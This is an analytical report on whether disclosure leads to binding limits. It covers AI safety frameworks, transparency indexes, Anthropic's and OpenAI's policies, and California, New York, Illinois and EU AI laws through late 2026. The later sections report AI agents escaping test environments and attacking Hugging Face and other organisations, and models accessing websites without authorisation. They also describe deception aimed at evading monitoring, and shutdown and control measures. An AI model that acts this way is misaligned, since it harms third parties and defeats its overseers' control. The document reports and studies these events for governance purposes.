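A campaign that can afford only one demand has to weigh an easier win against a less certain route to what it wants. The following example uses invented numbers:

- A direct demand for a limit succeeds with a chance of 0.15.
- A demand for disclosure succeeds with a chance of 0.7.
- If either demand fails, a limit still comes later with a chance of 0.1.
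- If the disclosure demand succeeds, a limit follows with an unknown chance, *q*.

The direct demand has a 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.1) = 0.235 chance of leading to a limit. Asking for disclosure first has a chance of 0.7*q* + (0.3 × 0.1), or 0.7*q* + 0.03. The two are equal when 0.7*q* = 0.205, or *q* is about 0.29, so asking for disclosure first gives the better chance only if a limit follows disclosure more than about 29 percent of the time.

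This calculation assumes that a limit in ten years is as good as one now. Suppose a late limit is worth half as much as an early one, because the harm continues in the meantime. The direct demand is then worth 0.15 + (0.085 × 0.5) = 0.1925 of an early limit, while disclosure first is worth half of 0.7*q* + 0.03, or 0.35*q* + 0.015. The break-even value of *q* rises to 0.1775 ÷ 0.35, or about 51 percent.

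Disclosure may also do some good by itself. If it is worth a tenth as much as an early limit, a 0.7 chance of getting it adds 0.07 to the value of asking for disclosure first. The break-even value then falls back to 0.1075 ÷ 0.35, or about 31 percent.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely the direct demand is to succeed. This table shows the break-even value of *q* for three different chances, with the other numbers unchanged:

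| Chance that the direct demand succeeds | A late limit is worth as much as an early one | A late limit is worth half | A late limit is worth half, and disclosure is worth a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 24% | 4% |
| 0.15 | 29% | 51% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 49% | 91% | 71% |

A campaign should usually ask for a limit if it has a fair chance of winning one directly, and accept disclosure if it has almost none, even if limits rarely follow.

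Most of the evidence on reporting laws and later limits helps estimate *q*. Roughly one in four governments with an energy-reporting law for buildings has later capped energy use or emissions, slightly below the 29 percent break-even point. But a campaign can't simply put that rate into the formula, because strong local support for climate policy would also have raised a direct demand's chance of success above 0.15.

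Displacement would lower *q*, though the experiments don't show by how much, because nobody knows how a loss of public support changes the chance that a law passes. Near the break-even point, even a modest effect could change which choice is better. If a limit would otherwise follow disclosure 35 percent of the time and displacement removed a fifth of those cases, *q* would fall to 28 percent and the direct demand would become slightly better. Pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules, could lower *q* much further if a disclosure law includes it.

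The value of disclosure itself can be estimated from the evidence on performance. For example, the relative fall of about 8 percent in UK-listed companies' emissions would be worth about a tenth as much as a limit that cut them by 80 percent. For conflict minerals, the value could be zero or negative, because violence spread in the gold-mining areas that the rule affected most.

Neither body of evidence helps to estimate the 0.15 or the 0.7, so campaigners have to judge both from the politics of their own case. They may not have to choose between the two approaches, because a campaign could ask for the limit first and turn to disclosure only if it loses. With *q* at 25 percent, the chance of getting a limit is 0.205 if the campaign starts with disclosure and 0.235 if it makes only the direct demand. Asking for the limit and then for disclosure gives a chance of 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.205), or about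 0.32.

That figure assumes that the campaign has the money and time for both fights, and that losing the first doesn't make the second harder to win. The carbon-tax experiments are mildly encouraging, because considering the tax first did not make people less willing to accept the milder policy. New York also kept its reporting law for buildings in 2009 after owners defeated the stricter requirement.

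## Whether AI safety frameworks and system cards have changed what developers do

Reports on toxic releases and carbon emissions contain quantities that readers can compare. Researchers can sometimes check those quantities against independent records, and some readers, such as large customers and state governments, can penalize a company for a bad figure. AI safety documents are harder to compare and check, and their readers have less power to penalize a company.

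In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released new models within about a week. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) wrote *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* to help people compare the models. That is hard even when two developers report the same test, because they may use different versions of it, give their models different tools or choose different settings.

These choices can greatly affect the reported results. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. A developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 percent, while a developer that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89 percent. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the model would look much safer under the first method. In a review of its own compliance in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques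 for drawing out a model's abilities, including multiple attempts, but it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

Outsiders also find the results hard to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies usually publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen.

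The US government checks some AI models itself, but the public can't see the results. In June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the standards for these reviews were still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal which companies took part.

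Readers who do find a problem can rarely impose a cost, although California can now fine large developers under SB 53.

### How much companies disclose

Wan and colleagues' study is the third edition of an index that scores developers of large, general-purpose AI models out of 100. Developers earn points for disclosing information such as how much energy they used in training or which risks they tested for.

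| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies prepared for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies and the researchers' own searches for six |

Part of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method, which let companies publish new information in the reports they prepared for the index. But that information was real and covered, on average, about 17 of the 100 points for each company, so the index seems to have made companies disclose more.

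The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the 100 points, scored several companies for the first time and had no prepared report from some of the others. Any of these changes could lower the average even if no company became more secretive. The two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 each, but leaving them out would raise the average only to about 46. Some well-known companies also scored much lower than the year before. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and OpenAI lost 14 points, though the questions were different from those of 2024.

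Companies have stopped disclosing some information they used to give, which is better evidence of a real retreat. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these.

Companies have also been more willing to describe what their models can do than what could go wrong. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the average developer earned 62 percent of the points for capabilities, 24 percent for risks and 26 percent for measures to reduce those risks. Developers have a commercial reason to publicise capabilities even if no one asks them to.

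Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, an index can embarrass the most secretive companies without giving the others much reason to improve. The index also does not measure whether a company's safeguards work, so IBM's score of 95 for disclosure does not show that its models are safe.

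### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent.

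Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, so a zero does not prove that its security was poor. Some of the companies also did little model-building of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

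Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed only because they did not make models that produce either. The eight that did averaged 84 percent. The wording of the commitments also left plenty of room for judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on a quarter of the answers, which the whole team then settled.

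Even a perfect score would not show that a company had changed its conduct because of its promise. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. This self-selection problem also affects studies of voluntary carbon reporting, and there are no scores from before July 2023 for comparison. The White House created no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment on what they have done to meet it.

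Developers have also released models without the safety documents that people expected. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, only several weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Later that month, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them.

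Disputes over whether a company broke a promise to publish reports are hard to settle when the promise covers only some models. The first version of the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than any already released, while the September 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either version, a company could release a widely used model slightly weaker than its best and argue that it owed the public no report. California's SB 53 has since made reports compulsory for new frontier models.

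### Safeguards that followed a published threshold

The best evidence that a framework can change conduct comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required a model that reached a certain level of dangerous capability to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

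Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and later led its revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without the policy the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse in this way. The classifiers affected many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure partners selling access to the models used the same protections. Karnofsky thinks the policy gave these people a common goal and someone to coordinate them.

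This account is plausible, but Karnofsky worked on the policy and has an interest in its reputation. It also describes pressure inside the company more than pressure from readers, and an unpublished policy might have had much of the same effect. Karnofsky believes publication helped because a company will try to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own public standard. He is less sure that stopping this kind of misuse deserved so much effort, and worries that the policy's emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

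Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard while it was trying to meet it. On 14 May 2025, the same month it switched on the safeguards, it changed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. In 2024 it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Both changes were small, and Anthropic announced them, whereas many of the companies that dropped their emissions targets did so without an announcement.

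OpenAI faced a more expensive decision with its model Astra. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" danger threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

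OpenAI had already started to tighten security during Astra's development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the model weights and more monitoring. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

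OpenAI released Astra two days later but restricted access to its most powerful cyber tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company has little commercial reason to annoy its customers with such interruptions, so the restrictions are good evidence that OpenAI changed its conduct.

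It is less clear whether the framework caused the change. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for the company's more urgent work on safeguards: Astra's possible Critical rating, and an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both happened within a few weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The framework may have determined which safeguards OpenAI needed and when, and the incident may have made managers take the work more seriously. Even without a published framework, OpenAI would have had reason to fear a major cyberattack by one of its users.

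A company can hold back a dangerous model without a published threshold. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said it would not publicly release its model Mythos, because the model was too good at finding software bugs, though it released a version several months later. Anthropic's policy had never included a formal threshold for cyberattacks, so OpenAI might also have restricted Astra without one.

OpenAI's decision in late September 2026 to drop the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra fits a published threshold even less well. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had fallen short on keeping to what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. Jain did not tie the decision to any threshold in the framework. OpenAI had just disclosed a similar failure, in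 which its models accessed Australian government websites without permission in June. The incidents and the attention they attracted probably influenced the decision more than the published framework did.

Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than OpenAI to make such judgements. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, called for independent regulators to monitor and verify safety. For both Astra models, OpenAI set the standard, ran the process and decided whether the result was good enough. Readers of its documents could learn what it had decided but could not make it change the decision.

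### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic described earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, contains no such pledge.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
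|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied pause | No pledge to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Standards for more capable models, many still undefined | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Overall assessments of risk | Published occasionally | A Risk Report every three to six months |

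The old pledge already had exceptions. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version went further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had also always been free to revise the whole policy.

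Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, starting with competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said it could not meet some of the higher standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state attackers.

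The second reason was that the thresholds proved vague. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models come out before such a trial ends, so even a clear result would describe an old model. This weakens the idea that disclosure will supply the evidence for a limit.

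The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to build defences against state-backed attackers in the time available without stopping development, possibly for years. He writes that this prospect distorted the company's risk assessments. Using an outside evaluator with no stake in the result would have been another way to address this problem.

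A change to one threshold shows why critics were suspicious. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on these risks for Opus 4.6, so the public did not lose that information, but the company was no longer obliged to provide such an explanation when a model reached the lower threshold.

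Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and dismissed people who doubted it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some critics said people had made career decisions because they believed the policy was binding. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from the trust it gained, and that its reversal will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

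Several of these critics did not want Anthropic to keep the pledge just because it had made it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for a promise it should never have made. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal and had never seen a voluntary pause as one of its main goals. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

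Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but later viewed it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its plans to a promise it would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and must explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. But they warn that the 11 other companies that now have similar frameworks could weaken their own promises without publishing anything extra in return.

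The old pledge appears to have influenced Anthropic when following it was affordable, even though nobody could penalise the company for withdrawing it. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, and it has kept them. It gave up the pledge before reaching the levels at which it might have had to stop development for years. Critics noticed at once and the press covered the change widely, but Anthropic did not restore the pledge.

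The roadmap is a weaker kind of promise. Anthropic calls its goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will grade its own progress. By 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, it had met two of the goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and the other was to write an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals are easy for outsiders to understand, but meeting them doesn't show that Anthropic's models have become safer. Anthropic has since replaced the security research goal with more detailed ones.

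The Risk Reports also rely mainly on Anthropic's account of itself. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public report. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement because managers alone no longer decide whether to request a review, but the reviewers still can't stop a release.

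Anthropic hopes that publishing the gap between its own safeguards and what it thinks the whole industry needs will eventually lead to better policy. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a contributor who appears to be Hubinger said the original plan had depended on governments turning voluntary policies into regulation. He now thought this extremely unlikely, and described the new policy as an attempt to reduce risk through transparency instead. The new plan also needs someone outside the company to act. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a believable warning because it would have been costly. They doubt that a report describing the risk as unacceptable would have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway.

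## From AI transparency laws to audits and limits, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic once hoped that evidence from developers would lead governments to regulate AI. California, home to several of the largest developers, has come closest to testing that idea. Its legislature passed limits on AI developers in 2024, but the governor vetoed them. The legislature passed a disclosure law instead in 2025 and will probably consider limits again in 2027.

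### A veto and a disclosure law

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to have safety protocols in place before training a model, to undergo a yearly audit by an outside assessor, and to be able to shut their models down completely. It would also have clarified their legal liability for harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used, and later violations up to 30 percent.

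Several of the largest developers fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, he agreed that the state needed safety protocols and could not wait for a catastrophe, but he feared the bill would hold back innovation. He then set up the working group that produced the California report on AI policy, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that report.

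SB 53 also became weaker on its way through the legislature. The Assembly Privacy Committee (2025) had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to none. In an analysis written just before the final vote, it listed changes that legislators had since made to meet opponents' concerns. Among other things, they had:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
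- let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks of models they use internally, instead of publishing them;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It is mainly a disclosure law, but it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A promise in a framework is therefore binding while it remains there, though the developer writes the promise and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations of these duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes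 New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### The return of audits and shutdown powers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors registered with the state to sell audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. These auditors may not check their own earlier work or take a job in which they have a financial interest. SB 813 lets the state give a higher, optional credential to "independent verification organisations". In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework". But according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although having one may reduce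 its legal liability.

Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of these laws' deadlines forward by about a year and gave a group of experts two months to recommend stronger ones. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), he asked them to consider placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to verify the frameworks and reports that state law already requires. He also asked them to consider requiring developers to have a "kill switch" for shutting down their most advanced models and to report incidents in which they lost control of a model. The order did not itself require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports.

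Newsom's administration released its recommendations on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed auditors would test models against them during training, development and use. CalMatters reports that officials might also assign the auditors, so that companies could not choose their own. This would address a problem that Rif Saurous, of the AI-testing organisation METR, had described to a state senate hearing: auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

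Under the proposed emergency shutdown power, officials could order a developer to halt a model if there were compelling evidence that it was about to cause a catastrophe and the developer could not or would not contain it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and have the state's emergency office investigate what had happened.

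The report also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state would gain the power to cap this work. This approach has an advantage over system cards, because the state could measure and limit computing power. The report does not recommend an immediate cap, so disclosure would come first. AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, wants a cap now because it fears that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

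All of these recommendations need new laws. The legislative session ended on 30 November, and every bill still pending lapsed. Newsom wanted action within 30 days, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had already drafted legislation. But the new legislature was due to meet for only about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra takes over as governor. The legislative expert Chris Micheli thought a special session before then was unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026).

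On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws he expected to pass within months. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) describes two proposals from state senators. Josh Becker's bill would control the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney's would set safety standards and require evaluations. Becerra has promised to write independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law, so both the outgoing and the incoming governor support the proposals. Neither governor has yet had to defend a finished bill against the companies it would cover.

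### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature also tried to set a binding limit. Its version of the RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 in return for amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth. As in California, the governor's objections turned a stricter proposal into something closer to a disclosure law.

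Illinois combined the two stages in SB 315, which resembles SB 53 but also requires annual audits from 2028. The audit requirement constrains developers because they can no longer decide whether anyone checks their claims, though it does not limit what they may build. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired the laws in both states. If so, California's disclosure law helped bring about an audit requirement in another state before California had one of its own.

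The European Union set binding limits on AI without first passing a disclosure-only law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies' published practices still influenced the details. A 2025 code of practice on how developers can meet these duties asks each of them to write a safety framework.

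The EU could skip the disclosure stage partly because it had decades of experience with product-safety law and no single official who could veto the act. Its example shows that a government can set binding duties for AI without first collecting years of reports. But California's legislature had tried to do the same with SB 1047, so the EU's success does not mean that Wiener could have won a binding limit in 2025 by holding out for one.

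| Measure | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Audits, shutdown capability, clearer liability | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports, reports of grave incidents | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for auditors, but no duty to have an audit | Law, taking effect in stages |
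| California's November recommendations | State standards, compulsory testing, shutdown orders, possible caps on AI that designs AI | Proposals |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Law, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, plus annual audits from 2028 | Law |
| EU AI Act | Duties to test models and reduce risks | Law, taking effect in stages |

### Why California returned to stricter measures

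Supporters of disclosure can point out that the new proposals build on SB 53. Evaluators can verify a developer's framework only if the developer has written one, and SB 53 requires large developers to write one. California would also extend its existing system for reporting incidents. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would have to report more kinds of incident.

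Some people had predicted this sequence. In a June 2025 article, Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a law firm expected California to begin with transparency, then add outside evaluation and finally regulate according to risk. In February 2026 Wiener said that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He said this five months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so he at least already believed that disclosure was not enough.

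But a comparison of the new proposals with SB 1047 suggests that SB 53 was not where most of the ideas came from:

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Recommendations (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Continuing tests by licensed auditors |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | Not required | The same, and the state could order it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours |
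| AI that designs AI | No cap | No cap | The state could impose a cap |

California's legislature had voted for audits and a shutdown capability before any developer filed a report under SB 53. When Newsom issued his order in September 2026, Wiener said he was glad that the framework "I laid out in 2024" was still guiding policy. Newsom now supported ideas that had been available for two years.

The incidents of July 2026 are the most obvious reason. For about two and a half days, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, which announced the incident on 21 July, says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. CalMatters describes Newsom's order as a response to growing public alarm. His office gave the same reason for the November recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s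 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

The public learned of these attacks from the companies involved, not from reports under SB 53. That law probably did not even require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. A developer has to report four kinds of event:

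1. Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

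The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale. The fourth category might have applied, but OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met all of its conditions. An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack more clearly. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. Legislators narrowed the definition to get the bill passed, and the resulting law missed the kind of incident that later alarmed the public.

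A report to the state would not have informed the public directly either, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law. The emergency office that receives them is only required to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. Newsom had ordered work on stricter rules before the first summary was due.

A bill in Congress has a similar gap. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model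 that OpenAI had not released. Legislators can act quickly after an incident, but they need to know how it happened to write a rule that would cover the next one.

SB 53 may still have made it easier to respond to the attacks. Its narrow definition was a specific fault that campaigners could try to correct, and Newsom asked his experts to correct it. Industry opposition had been one of the main barriers in 2024, but companies had since become less hostile to outside checks. By September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would accept outside evaluators, and Anthropic was encouraged by the November recommendations on independent evaluation. It is hard to credit SB 53 for this change, though, because companies had just seen their own models break into other organisations' systems.

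The midterm elections on 3 November came too late to explain the auditor laws or Newsom's first order, though he may have had voters in mind, since many people expect him to run for president in 2028. The results matter more for what happens next. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and full control of six more states. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. This isn't necessarily a mandate for shutdown powers, because the question combined two issues, and a voter worried about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about AI audits.

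On this evidence, Newsom acted in September 2026 more because of the incidents than because of the disclosure law, SB 53, though SB 53 influenced how he proposed to act. Without the attacks, California might still have returned to audits eventually, as Wiener expected, but probably more slowly and under a later governor. SB 53 did not displace the stricter bill, SB 1047, which had already failed. Less than a year after signing SB 53, Newsom was asking for measures from SB 1047, so the disclosure law evidently did not satisfy him once the danger became visible.

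### How a published promise can become enforceable

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws not written for AI. One prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which in this case means conduct that endangers the community.

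The first law is the one that could turn a published promise into a constraint. OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges these statements were misleading because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and failed to follow its own policies. If a court agrees, OpenAI will have broken the law by making those statements, even if nothing required it to make them. The state only needs to show that the statements were likely to deceive the public, not that a particular customer relied on them and lost money.

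In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the testing itself put the public at risk, so the claim could succeed even if the court found all of OpenAI's statements honest. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order would place a binding limit on OpenAI only.

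OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

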